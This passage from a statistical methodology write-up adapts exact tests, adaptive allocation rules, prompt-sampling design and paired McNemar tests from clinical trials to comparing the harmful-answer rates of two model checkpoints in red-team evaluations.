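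Baas and colleagues had to guess the lengths of the side-by-side sequences because the original report does not give them. In their simulations, the survival test's error rate was close to 5%, but it was significantly above 5% at 28% of the success rates they tried with both arms equal. The exact tests kept the error rate at or below 5% and had slightly more power at the success rates observed in the trial. The original analysis was therefore nearly right, unlike the Wald test under Neyman allocation. Still, a p-value of exactly 0.05 leaves little room for even a slightly inflated error rate.

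### When B is worse than A

These tests guard against false claims when the two rates are equal. An evaluator who wants to claim that B is safer must also guard against false claims when B is worse.

With a fixed split, those cases need no separate check. *Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials* (2021) cites proofs by Röhmel and Mansmann, and later Frick, that if the ranking meets at least one half of Barnard's convexity condition, the worst case lies at the boundary of the null hypothesis, which here is p_A = p_B. This is because turning one of B's harmless answers into a harmful one can only count against B.

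Under an adaptive rule, raising B's rate of harmful responses can also change which checkpoint receives later queries. Suppose play-the-winner allocates three queries, starting with B. The rule tries A only after B gives a harmful response, and B ends up with a lower observed rate than A with probability 2 × p_A × p_B × (1 − p_B). If A's rate is 10%, raising B's rate from 10% to 50% increases this probability from 1.8% to 5%, so B is more likely to look safer than A even though it has become more harmful.

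The overall worst case in that example still lies at equal rates, because the probability also rises with p_A. But a perverse enough rule can move it. Suppose the evaluator has a very large budget and declares B safer if its observed rate is at least 40 points lower than A's. The rule starts with one query to A:

- If the answer is harmful, the rule measures B accurately. If B's rate is between 50% and 60%, A gets no more queries.
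- If the answer is harmless, the rule sends one query to B. If that answer is harmless too, the rule measures A accurately, and if A's rate is between 40% and 50%, B gets no more queries.
- In every other case the rule measures both checkpoints accurately.

When the rates are equal, the probability of falsely declaring B safer is at most about 60%. When A's rate is 45% and B's is 55%, that probability is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 70%.

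Nobody would use this rule, but it proves that the shortcut for fixed splits does not always work for adaptive ones. An evaluator making a one-sided claim should therefore also compute the error rate for pairs with p_B above p_A, which adds little work because the path coefficients are the same for every pair. Tests that condition on the total need the same check, because their guarantee also assumes equal rates.

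### How large a budget is feasible

The number of possible final tables limits the exact calculation. Jacko (2019) points out in *BinaryBandit* that four counts adding up to n can take (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 different values, which grows roughly as n³/6. Storing one number for each table takes about 1.2 gigabytes when n is 999, and the work of filling in all the earlier tables grows as n⁴/24. Baas, Jacko and Villar put the limit for their tests at around 1,000 participants on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Jacko reached 4,440 in a related problem that needs less storage, but the calculation took days.

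Comparing 2% with 1% needs about 4,600 queries, which is too many for this method on an ordinary computer. But when harm is rare, most of the tables are irrelevant, such as those in which half or all of the answers are harmful.

The number of harmful answers never goes down, so a table with 70 harmful answers can only have come from tables with 70 or fewer. An evaluator who has seen 70 can drop everything above that from the recursion and still get the exact p-value given the total. With a ceiling of 150 harmful answers, about twice what the planning formula predicts, the savings are large:

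| Query budget n | All final tables | Tables with at most 150 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 million | 10 million |
| 4,600 | 16 billion | 52 million |
| 47,000 | 17 trillion | 540 million |

For 4,600 queries, the calculation then takes about as much work as a full one with 1,300, which would take between minutes and hours, judging by Jacko's timings. For the 47,000 queries needed to tell 0.2% from 0.1%, the work is about the same as for a full calculation with 4,200, which would take days but fit in memory. These estimates come from counting tables and assume that the rule uses only the four counts and that its allocation probabilities are quick to compute, which is true of the Neyman formula but less so of Thompson's rule.

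The generalised Boschloo test needs one more step, because it must hold at every common rate, including rates at which totals above 150 are likely. The evaluator can commit in advance to using the raised threshold for totals up to 150 and the ordinary test given the total above that. The ordinary test keeps within 2.5% in each direction at every total, so the error rate in one direction at a common rate p is at most

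the sum over s ≤ 150 of P(total = s) × P(false declaration given s) + 2.5% × P(total > 150)

The totals are binomial, so we can easily check that this stays below 2.5% for every p. The larger calculation is needed only if the experiment produces more than 150 harmful answers.

### Simulation with a proven bound

When a rule depends on too much information to tabulate, the evaluator can simulate the whole experiment many times and choose the cut-off from the results. But ordinary simulation covers only the rates the evaluator tried, as ARREST showed, and each estimated error rate is uncertain.

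*Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) deals with both. It proves an inequality that limits how much the probability of any event, such as a false declaration, can change when the underlying rates move a given distance. Simulations at a grid of rates then give bounds on that probability for all the rates in between. The method can cover the whole null hypothesis, including pairs in which B is worse than A, but only within a bounded range of rates. In a test on a four-arm Bayesian trial that could drop arms early, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2.5%, and the actual rate was probably about 2.3%.

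The amount of simulation needed depends mainly on the range of rates and hardly at all on how complicated the rule is. For 4,600 queries and a rate between 0.1% and 10% shared by both checkpoints, a rough calculation from their inequality suggests about a thousand grid points, if the bound between points may exceed the simulated error rate by a twentieth. Covering unequal rates as well would take many more. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than an exact test's, because the cut-off comes from random simulations and the 2.5% limit holds on average over the cut-offs they might have produced.

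The evaluator also has to run the test at a level slightly stricter than the permitted error rate, because simulation can show that an error rate is below a limit but never that it equals the limit. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) measured the effect on a standard test of whether two treatments are equivalent, using 100,000 simulated studies in each of 252 scenarios. At its nominal 5% level, the test failed the check because the upper bound on its error rate was 5.4%. It passed at 4.52%, which reduced power by 1.3 percentage points on average and 2.9 at most.

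## How much power adaptive allocation gains under exact tests

An exact test limits false declarations under any allocation rule, but an evaluator also needs to know whether adapting the allocation makes real differences easier to detect. Baas, Pin and colleagues calculated the power of six allocation rules under exact tests, for trials of 50 and 250 patients.

No published study seems to have tried these designs on model checkpoints, so the harm rates below are converted from success rates in hypothetical trials with patients. B is always the safer checkpoint. The conversion is sound if query outcomes are independent and each checkpoint's harm rate stays constant, as the calculations assume for patient outcomes and success rates.

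### Six rules

Every adaptive trial in the study starts with a burn-in of six patients per arm. The tests allow a 2.5% chance of a false declaration in each direction, or 5% in total. The rules are:

- equal allocation
- Neyman allocation, using the doubly adaptive biased coin with γ = 2
- tempered Neyman allocation, which tosses a fair coin whenever the Neyman rule would favour the treatment that looks worse
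- Bayesian randomisation, in Thall and Wathen's version with the rising exponent
- a rule optimised for power
- the same optimised rule with a limit that protects patients.

For each rule, the study compares the conditional test given the total, the unconditional test ranked by the Wald statistic, and the generalised Boschloo test. It also includes the ordinary Wald test, which isn't exact.

Some of these rules favour the treatment with more successes, so their allocation depends on what counts as a success. Bayesian randomisation sends more queries to the safer checkpoint if a success is a harmless answer, and more to the less safe one if a success is a harmful answer. Equal and Neyman allocation are the same either way.

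### The optimised rule

The optimised rule comes from a constrained Markov decision process. In such a process, someone chooses an action at each step, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. Here the state is the table of four counts, and the action is the probability that A gets the next query, which can be 5%, 50% or 95%.

A computer finds the best action for each table by working backwards from the final tables, each of which is either significant or not. It works out the best choice for the last query, then for the one before it, and so on back to the burn-in.

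Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, developed the method to get as many treatment successes as possible while keeping average error and average power within set limits. Baas, Pin and colleagues made power the goal instead. Their rule maximises the probability that the Wald statistic passes 1.96, averaged over all pairs of rates from 0% to 100%. It must also obey two limits on false declarations:

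- Averaged over all the rates the two arms could share, the error rate is at most 4.5%.
- At each common rate of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, it is at most 5%.

Suppose a final table has h_A harmful answers out of n_A from A and h_B out of n_B from B, with h out of n in total. If the table is significant, it adds this much to the average power:

g × [h_A! (n_A − h_A)! / (n_A + 1)!] × [h_B! (n_B − h_B)! / (n_B + 1)!]

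It also adds this much to the average error rate:

g × h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

The allocation rule can change only g, the path coefficient, so a good rule steers the experiment towards significant tables that add a lot to power and little to error. In outline, the program penalizes breaking each limit, works backwards through the tables, and adjusts the penalties until the limits hold. The resulting rule is close to the best possible, but not always the best.

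The patient-protecting version must also give the better treatment to at least half the patients on average, for several ranges of success rates. This requirement reduces power hardly at all. With 250 patients, this version can give about 95% of them the better treatment when the gap is large, probably because the last allocations hardly matter once the result is clear. An evaluator can use the simpler version, which doesn't have this requirement.

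### Results with 50 queries

The table shows the power of each rule under the exact test that suits it best. The Bayesian figures are rounded because the study's tables give slightly different values.

| Rule | A 10%, B 1% | A 30%, B 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18.6% | 89.4% |
| Neyman | 8.9% | 85.4% |
| Tempered Neyman, never favouring the more harmful checkpoint | 21.6% | 91.0% |
| Bayesian, favouring the more harmful checkpoint | 16% | 86% |
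| Bayesian, favouring the safer checkpoint | 24% | 89% |
| Optimised for power | 22.6% | 92.0% |

Neyman allocation has less than half the power of an equal split in the first column. For rates of 10% and 5%, its power is 4.3%, compared with 7.2% for an equal split. An evaluator who ignored the answers and declared a difference at random in 5% of evaluations would have higher power than Neyman allocation, at 5%.

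The optimised rule has more power than an equal split for every pair of rates the study lists at this size except 50% and 1%, where both have over 99% power. The gain is largest for rates of 20% and 1%, where the patient-protecting version has 70.5% power and the equal split has 64.2%.

### Why Neyman allocation loses here

With the ordinary Wald test, Neyman allocation has 33% power to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 1%, compared with 19% for an equal split. But when both checkpoints have a rate of 10%, the test falsely declares a difference 13.7% of the time under Neyman allocation and 4.9% under an equal split. An exact test has to remove those false declarations, which also removes much of the apparent power.

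The Neyman formula also requires enough harmful answers to estimate both rates well. With harmful-answer rates of 10% and 1%, 50 queries split equally produce fewer than three harmful answers on average. The evidence for B's safety is then mostly that B gave no harmful answers, which is weak evidence if B received few queries.

A calculation with Fisher's test and splits fixed in advance shows how much this matters:

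| Queries to A / B | Harmful answers needed from A if B gives none | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 38 / 12, the Neyman split | 12 | 0.02% |
| 25 / 25 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 12 / 38 | 3 | 8.4% |

If checkpoint A gets three quarters of the queries, most harmful answers will come from A even when the two rates are equal, so it takes a long run of harmful answers from A to show a difference. If A gets only a quarter, three harmful answers from A and none from B would already be surprising if the rates were equal. This is probably why Bayesian randomisation does better here when it favours the safer checkpoint.

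The advantage fades as harmful answers accumulate. With 250 queries and the same two rates, Bayesian randomisation that favours the safer checkpoint has 91% power, compared with 93% for an equal split.

### Some of the gain comes from breaking ties

Tempered Neyman allocation stays close to an equal split when harmless answers count as successes and both checkpoints are fairly safe. For rates of 10% and 1%, the conditional test has 21.3% power under this rule but 2.8% under an exactly equal split, where it is the same as Fisher's test. The two allocations differ too little to explain this gap in power.

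The tempered rule gains power because it lets the test use more of the permitted error. With 25 queries each, four harmful answers from A and none from B always give a p-value of 0.055, so Fisher's test never declares a difference on that result. Under the tempered rule, A might have had 22 queries or 28. Four harmful answers out of 22 are slightly stronger evidence than four out of 28, so the conditional test can declare a difference in some of these cases but not others. When both checkpoints give harmful answers at a rate of 10%, the rate of false declarations rises from 0.9% to 4.5%, which is close to the limit.

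Chance variation in the split therefore works partly as a tie-breaker. An evaluator can get most of this benefit by keeping the equal split and using a less conservative test, such as the unconditional test, which has 18.6% power with 25 queries per checkpoint.

The same effect probably explains part of the optimised rule's gain. When both rates are 50%, the unconditional test's false positive rate is 3.7% after an equal split and 4.9% after the optimised rule. The study did not compare the optimised rule with an equal split analysed by the knapsack test, whose significant tables are chosen to maximise power. That comparison would show how much of the gain requires adaptation.

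### Results with 250 queries

With the larger budget, the differences between rules mostly shrink, and an equal split is the best of the four when harm is rarest. The table again uses the best exact test for each rule. The Bayesian column shows the version that favours the more harmful checkpoint.

| Rates of A and B | Expected harmful answers, equal split | Equal | Optimised | Neyman | Bayesian |
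|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 7.5 | 45.5% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 40% |
| 10% and 1% | 14 | 93.0% | 92.6% | 89.3% | 90% |
| 20% and 10% | 38 | 60.1% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 54% |
| 50% and 30% | 100 | 89.7% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 86% |

The optimised rule does worse than an equal split when the rates are 5% and 1% because its objective gives equal weight to every pair of rates, and only one pair in a hundred has both rates below 10%. When both rates are 1%, the unconditional test falsely declares a difference 0.7% of the time after this rule, compared with 2.2% after an equal split. The test therefore leaves more of the permitted error unused at the rates that matter most for checkpoints.

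Baas, Pin and colleagues point out that trialists can use historical data to choose the weights and the rates at which the limits apply. An evaluator who expects both checkpoints to be fairly safe could put most of the weight on rates below 10%. That might recover the lost power, but the study didn't test it.

### Matching the test to the rule

Under an equal split, the unconditional test usually has the most power of the three exact tests. The gap is large when harm is rare:

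| Equal split | Fisher | Boschloo | Unconditional, ranked by the Wald statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 queries, 10% and 1% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| 250 queries, 5% and 1% | 29.8% | 36.3% | 45.5% |
| 250 queries, 20% and 10% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |

With 25 queries to each checkpoint and no harmful answers from B, Fisher's test requires six harmful answers from A to reach significance, Boschloo's requires five, and the unconditional test requires four. Five harmful answers from A give a Fisher p-value of 0.0251, just above the 0.025 threshold.

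Boschloo's test is always at least as powerful as Fisher's, but these figures show that an evaluator can get much more power than Boschloo's test gives when few harmful answers are likely. The gain comes with a weaker guarantee. If two equally safe checkpoints give four harmful answers in 50 queries, all four come from the same checkpoint about one time in nine, and the unconditional test then declares a difference. Its overall error rate stays below 5% because four is only one of the possible totals. An evaluator who agrees with Fisher that the total should be treated as fixed will not accept a one-in-nine error rate.

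Adaptive rules often reverse which test is more powerful. Baas, Jacko and Villar studied randomised dynamic programming, which aims for as many successes as possible, in trials of 60, 240 and 960 patients. They found that the conditional test given the total was more powerful than the unconditional test for almost every pair of success rates, with the clearest differences in the smaller trials. When both success rates were at least 90% (harm rates of 10% or less), even Fisher's test with a lowered threshold was clearly more powerful than the unconditional test.

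The reason is that the unconditional test uses a single cut-off, which must be strict enough for the common rate at which the Wald statistic is least reliable. After Neyman allocation of 250 queries, the test's error rate is therefore only 0.8% when both rates are 50%. When the rates are 50% and 30%, its power is 73%, compared with 90% for the generalised Boschloo test.

The generalised Boschloo test is therefore usually the best choice after Neyman or Bayesian allocation. The optimised rule mostly works best with the unconditional test, because the rule's limits already keep the Wald test's error rate fairly even. The exception is again rare harm in the larger trial. For harm rates of 5% and 1% with 250 queries, the optimised rule has 42.2% power with the conditional or Boschloo test and 35.9% with the unconditional test.

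The optimised rule does poorly under a randomisation test, which holds the answers fixed and compares the observed result with the results of other allocations the rule could have made. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 250 queries and rates of 5% and 1%, the rule had 21% power, compared with 39% for an equal split. Baas, Pin and colleagues suggest that its power is low because its allocation probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% leave too few plausible alternative allocations. The rule is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who might need a randomisation test.

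### How long the burn-in should be

A longer burn-in makes an adaptive design more like an equal split. Tang and colleagues calculated the effect of every possible burn-in length for trials of 60 and 240 patients that use Thompson's rule afterward.

They first tested for a difference with the posterior probability that one treatment is better, setting the cut-off so that the error rate was 5% when both success rates were 50%. The highest error rate at any common success rate was:

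| Share of patients in the burn-in | 60 patients | 240 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Half | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| All, so allocation is equal | 4.7% | 5.7% |

A burn-in reduces the excess but does not reliably remove it, so Tang and colleagues recommend exact tests whenever false positives must be strictly controlled. With 60 patients, the conditional test has higher average power than the unconditional test if the burn-in is under 15 patients per arm, and lower if it is longer. With 240 patients and a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points, the conditional test is more powerful for burn-ins of up to about 80 patients per arm.

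Both tests have more power on average with equal allocation throughout than with no burn-in, but the best burn-in length can fall between the two. With 240 patients, the conditional test's average power peaks at a burn-in of about 100 per arm, when only the last 40 patients are allocated adaptively. Tie-breaking may explain this too, since a little variation in the split makes Fisher's test less conservative.

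Tang and colleagues also redesigned the ARREST trial, which had a maximum of 150 patients, using burn-ins of 30, 45, 60 or 75 patients per arm instead of 15. Under the survival rates the trial's designers had assumed, longer burn-ins raised power but lowered the share of patients on the better treatment.

With a burn-in of 30 per arm and an exact stopping threshold, the design had about the same power as the original, whose threshold was not exact. With an exact threshold but the original burn-in of 15, power fell below 80% for some of the pairs of survival rates that Tang and colleagues tried, all of them 25 percentage points apart.

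The longest burn-in, 75 per arm, gave over 95% power with a threshold calibrated at a 12% survival rate. But it also ruled out early stopping, so equal allocation does not account for all of that power. Tang and colleagues were balancing power against the number of patients on the better treatment. A red-team evaluator has no patients, and so has much less reason to shorten the burn-in.

### From 250 queries to several thousand

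These trials are far smaller than most checkpoint comparisons need to be. Telling a 2% rate of harmful answers from a 1% rate takes 4,600 queries, which produce about 70 harmful answers. The study's closest results by that count use 250 queries, with rates of either 20% and 10% (38 expected harmful answers) or 50% and 30% (100 expected). In both cases, the equal, Neyman and optimised rules are within about two percentage points of one another in power.

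Gains at 4,600 queries are likely to be about as small. Ideal Neyman allocation saves 3% of queries when the rates are 2% and 1%, which at 80% power is equivalent to only about one percentage point of power. That figure ignores the losses from estimating the rates and from making the test exact, so the real gain could be zero or negative.

The optimised rule would also be very hard to compute. The number of tables in each backward pass grows as the fourth power of the budget, so a pass for 4,600 queries would take over 100,000 times as much work as one for 250. Baas, Pin and colleagues already describe the computing time as relatively long.

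Small budgets arise when each attack takes a human expert hours, and strong attacks can raise harm rates enough for 50 queries to be useful. When the two checkpoints have harm rates of 40% and 10%, an equal split of 50 queries has 69.0% power and the optimised rule has 72.7%. By the usual large-sample approximation, adding about four queries to the equal split would give the same improvement.

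## How prompts are drawn, repeated and paired

The exact tests and power figures so far assume that a checkpoint's answers are independent and that every answer has the same probability of being harmful. Some prompts elicit harmful answers far more often than others, but the probability is still the same for every answer if the evaluator draws each prompt at random from the pool and uses it for a single query.

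### One fresh prompt per query

If every prompt in a pool gets a harmful answer from checkpoint A 2% of the time, a randomly drawn prompt gets a harmful answer with probability 2%. The same is true if 2% of the prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. The draws are independent in both cases, so the number of harmful answers in 500 queries has the same binomial distribution. Variation between prompts doesn't make the estimated rate less precise than the usual formula implies, because the variance of a single result, p(1 − p), already includes it.

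Each query must also start a new conversation, and the checkpoint, its settings and the judge must stay the same throughout the test.

### Working through a fixed suite

An evaluator with a suite of 400 prompts will usually use no prompt twice, which makes the answers slightly dependent. If four of the 400 prompts would get a harmful answer, the first query has a 1% chance of getting one. If it does, the chance on the second query falls to 3 in 399, or about 0.75%.

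The labels are still exchangeable, meaning that if s of the n answers are harmful, all C(n, s) orderings of the labels are equally probable. Shuffling the suite guarantees this as long as each prompt is as likely to get a harmful answer from A as from B. The exact tests that condition on the total number of harmful answers require only that the labels be exchangeable, so they remain valid for a fixed split and for an adaptive rule.

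Unconditional tests, including Boschloo's, also assume that the total number of harmful answers follows a binomial distribution, which may not hold in a small suite. Suppose a suite has 50 prompts, of which four always get a harmful answer from both checkpoints and the rest never do. If the evaluator sends half the prompts to one checkpoint and half to the other, the total is always four. With that total, the unconditional test ranked by the Wald statistic gives a false positive about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. This discrepancy becomes small when the suite is much larger than the number of queries.

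Exchangeability requires more than equal failure rates. If two checkpoints each fail on 1% of the suite but on different prompts, the conditional test is no longer exact. With a fixed split, this mostly makes the test more cautious, because the difference between the observed rates varies less than the test assumes.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Evaluators often ask the same prompt several times, because a model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse once and comply the next time. Suppose the evaluator collects m answers to each prompt. A single answer has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The number of harmful answers among the m then has variance

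mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

With independent answers it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the variance is 5.5 times as large as it would be if every answer came from a separate prompt. A thousand answers to 100 prompts therefore carry as much information as 182 answers to separate prompts.

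A correlation that high is quite possible. The correlation equals the variance of the prompts' individual harm rates divided by p(1 − p). If 4% of prompts get a harmful answer half the time and the others never do, the overall rate p is 2% and the correlation is 0.49. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, repeated answers are nearly identical and the correlation is close to 1.

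Ignoring the repetition makes the standard error too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. If A and B each answer their own prompts ten times, a test at the 5% level then has a false positive rate of about 40% in large samples. Using an exact test does not correct this, because repeated answers are neither independent nor exchangeable across the two checkpoints.

More repeats can't make up for a shortage of prompts, because the effective number of independent answers never exceeds the number of prompts divided by ρ. Ten prompts sampled 246 times each yield 2,460 answers, but at a correlation of ρ = 0.5 those are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

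*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) always treats the unique prompt, not the individual answer, as the unit of analysis. For one set of harm rates, the researchers had 670 answers to 52 prompts but had not kept each answer's label, so they could not estimate the correlation between answers to the same prompt. They calculated the interval as if they had only 52 observations, which assumes a correlation of 1 and makes the interval about 3.6 times wider than counting every answer would.

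Kaur gives an example of the problem with mixing the two units. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the observed rate per answer could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

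The measured correlation between answers to the same prompt varies widely. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which measured problem-solving rather than safety, four answers to one problem gave as much information as 3.2 independent answers for one model, but only about 1.3 for some others. The paper concludes that, for a fixed number of answers, one per prompt gives the most precise estimate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight variants of Google's Gemini models, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was only 0.171, but each prompt appeared about 25 times, so the responses gave as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. The published intervals did not account for this correlation, so they were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

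Repeats are useful when the evaluator cares about particular prompts, such as a known jailbreak that the developer has tried to fix. Ten answers to that jailbreak are ten independent pieces of evidence about it, so the design effect doesn't apply, but those answers are weak evidence about other attacks.

### Families of similar prompts

Prompts with different wording can be correlated too. Kaur notes that benchmark writers often build prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical requests, has 480 prompts built from 24 scenarios. Each scenario has 20 versions, which combine four methods of attack with five styles of persuasion. *BioDisclose* averages the 20 results and compares models on the 24 scenario rates. If the correlation within a scenario were 0.3, the 480 prompts would be worth about 72 independent ones, so a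 method that estimates the correlation could recover some precision. With only 24 scenarios, though, that estimate would be rough.

A large dataset may contain the same test case many times. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports 60,112 scored answers from six models, each run in four deployment set-ups. That comes to roughly 2,500 test cases, and the study clusters its standard errors by case.

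An evaluator who plans to adapt the split has another reason to avoid families of similar prompts. If ten paraphrases of a successful attack arrive in a row while most queries are going to A, A produces most of the harmful answers. Shuffling the whole pool before the test reduces this risk, and drawing one prompt per family removes it.

### Attacks that improve during the test

Even with a new prompt for every query, the harm rate can change during the test. Human attackers get better with practice, and a provider may update its software. If the pool is sorted by topic, the hardest requests may all come at the end.

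Suppose A and B are in fact the same model. The attacks succeed 1% of the time in the first 500 queries and 5% of the time in the next 500. After a few chance results, the allocation rule moves from a 50/50 split to 80/20 in favour of A. These are the expected counts:

| Queries | Harm rate of both | Harmful / queries, A | Harmful / queries, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 1% | 2.5 / 250 | 2.5 / 250 |
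| Next 500 | 5% | 20 / 400 | 5 / 100 |
| All 1,000 | | 22.5 / 650 = 3.5% | 7.5 / 350 = 2.1% |

B looks much safer only because it missed most of the stronger attacks. With these splits, a score test would falsely declare B safer about a fifth of the time, when the rate should be 2.5%. A bigger budget raises the error rate, because the spurious gap stays the same while the standard error shrinks. With 10,000 queries split the same way, the error rate would be about 97%. Under a constant split, A and B would each show 3%.

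Villar and colleagues simulated trials of 100 patients, with an initial success rate of 30%, to find how much drift in that rate would inflate false positives. Thompson's rule, even with its rising exponent, produced substantially more false positives when the success rate rose by 8 points or more over the trial. So did the forward-looking Gittins index, which plans ahead to treat as many patients successfully as possible. The failure-limiting rule of Rosenberger and colleagues was practically unaffected. Villar and colleagues did not test Neyman allocation, but it can reach an 80/20 split when harm is rare, so it is probably vulnerable to drift too.

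### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test removes the effect of drift by keeping every answer in its place in time. For two checkpoints it works like this:

1. List the labels in the order in which they arrived.
2. Rerun the allocation rule from the start with new random draws. Whichever checkpoint gets a query, give it the label on the list.
3. Calculate the gap between the two observed rates under this new assignment.
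4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, with a gap at least as favourable to B as the real gap.

If the checkpoints respond identically, the real assignment is one more run of the rule, so its gap should be similar to the gaps from other runs. The evaluator doesn't need to model the drift.

Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, tried this on simulated trials of 50 patients, with a continuous outcome and an extreme drift of ten standard deviations over the trial. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level gave 20.5% false positives under an adaptive rule and 5.0% under equal randomisation. The randomisation test gave 5.0% under the adaptive rule.

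They then proved that the test keeps its error rate under any shape of drift, provided that, given the outcomes so far, the next outcome does not depend on which arm the earlier patients received. In red-teaming, this allows attackers to improve with practice but not to tailor later prompts to what worked on checkpoint A. Breaking the condition may do little harm in some cases. In a simulation where each patient's prognosis depended on the current allocation probability, the error rate was 6.4%.

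The randomisation test has less power because it can only use the randomness in the allocation. In the four-query experiment, if A's first answer is harmful and the rest are harmless, the rule always sends the last two queries to B because it favours whichever checkpoint looks safer. All the reruns are then identical to the real experiment, so the p-value is 1. The exact test given the total gives 0.25 because it also counts experiments in which the harmful answer came later. The randomisation test can't include those, since attacks may have been more or less effective later on.

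Simon and Simon chose treatment effects that an equal split would detect 90% of the time, and measured how often the adaptive rule with a randomisation test detected them:

| Patients | Drift | Power | Power with allocation capped at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 76% | 82% |
| 50 | One standard deviation | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | None | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | One standard deviation | 83% | 84% |

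Villar and colleagues found a bigger loss of power with the Gittins rule, which skews allocation much more towards one arm. In trials of 150 patients with success rates of 30% and 70% and no drift, equal allocation had 99% power. The Gittins rule had 81% power with an adjusted Fisher test and 61% with a randomisation test.

### Blocks and a fixed order of prompts

Working in blocks loses less power. The evaluator fixes the split for a block of, say, 200 queries, assigns the prompts in that block to A and B in random order, and compares the checkpoints only within blocks. In the example with improving attacks, equal rates imply that A should produce half of the harmful answers in the first 500 queries and 80% of those in the next 500. A's expected total is then 22.5 out of 30, exactly the figure in the table, so the spurious difference disappears.

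To compute an exact p-value, the evaluator holds the number of harmful answers in each block fixed and simulates the blocks in order, using the allocation rule to choose each new split from the simulated results. This is also a randomisation test, but it has more possible assignments because the answers within a block can go to either checkpoint.

Villar and colleagues cite earlier work by Karrison and colleagues in which analysing the data by stage removed the extra false positives caused by a steady upward trend. Villar and colleagues also tried including the trend in a statistical model. With a 16-point drift, this gave the Gittins rule 74% power, compared with 60% for the randomisation test, but the model has to describe the trend correctly.

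An uneven split between the checkpoints loses information, and blocking does not recover it. When the two rates are close, the information in a block is proportional to the product of the two checkpoints' shares of its queries. An 80/20 block therefore has 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the information in an evenly split one. In the example, the uneven block also has most of the harmful answers.

Preventing the drift is often simpler. The evaluator can finish developing the attacks, freeze them, and shuffle them into a fixed order before the test begins. Freezing does not in itself reduce the test's power, but it stops the attackers from improving during the test. If they had frozen their attacks at the 1% stage, 1,000 queries would have produced about 10 harmful answers instead of 30. It is therefore better to use part of the budget to develop strong attacks first.

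Human judges' standards can drift even when the prompts are frozen. An adaptive rule needs labels while the test is running, so judges who grow stricter or more tired may label early and late answers differently. With a fixed split, they can wait until every answer is in, then label the answers in random order without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

### The same prompt for both checkpoints

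An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by sending every prompt to both checkpoints. Both then face equally difficult attacks, and sending the two queries together also avoids differences in timing. Most drug trials can't do this, because a patient who has taken one treatment is no longer in the same condition to try the other.

Each prompt now has one of four results. If both answers are harmful or both are harmless, the pair adds nothing to the difference between the checkpoints. In the other pairs, called discordant, only one checkpoint gives a harmful answer. If the checkpoints have equal rates of harmful answers, a discordant pair is as likely to count against A as against B, so the exact McNemar test treats discordant pairs as fair coin tosses. With 8 discordant pairs, 7 of them against A, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 7 heads in 8 tosses, which is 9/256, or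 about 0.035.

The invented result from the start, 10 harmful answers from A and 5 from B in 500 queries each, shows how much the overlap matters:

| Prompts on which both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.031 |

With separate prompts for each checkpoint, Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.149. Pairing makes little difference if A and B fail on different prompts, but it makes the evidence much stronger if A also fails on every prompt that B fails on. Five discordant pairs still can't reach the 2.5% level. Six are enough if the same checkpoint fails in all six, which gives a p-value of 0.016.

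The McNemar test requires only random, unrelated prompts, each used once. It remains valid when checkpoints with equal failure rates fail on different prompts. An evaluator who collects several answers per prompt should average each checkpoint's results on each prompt, then compare the averages prompt by prompt.

Like Fisher's test, the exact McNemar test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and recommended the mid-p variant. This variant gives 0.016 instead of 0.031 in the last row of the table, but like Fisher's mid-p-value, it doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of false claims.

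### When pairing beats an uneven split

Pairing forces an equal split of queries, so it gives up whatever Neyman allocation would save. It makes up for that loss only if the two checkpoints' failures are similar enough.

Let ρ now be the correlation between A's and B's answers to the same prompt, with σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations as before. A budget of n queries pays for n/2 pairs, so the variance of the estimated difference is

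2(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

The Neyman split with separate prompts gives (σ_A + σ_B)²/n. Pairing is more precise when its variance is smaller:

2σ_A² + 2σ_B² − 4ρσ_Aσ_B < σ_A² + σ_B² + 2σ_Aσ_B

Moving everything except the correlation term to one side leaves (σ_A − σ_B)² < 4ρσ_Aσ_B, so pairing wins if

ρ > (σ_A − σ_B)² / (4σ_Aσ_B)

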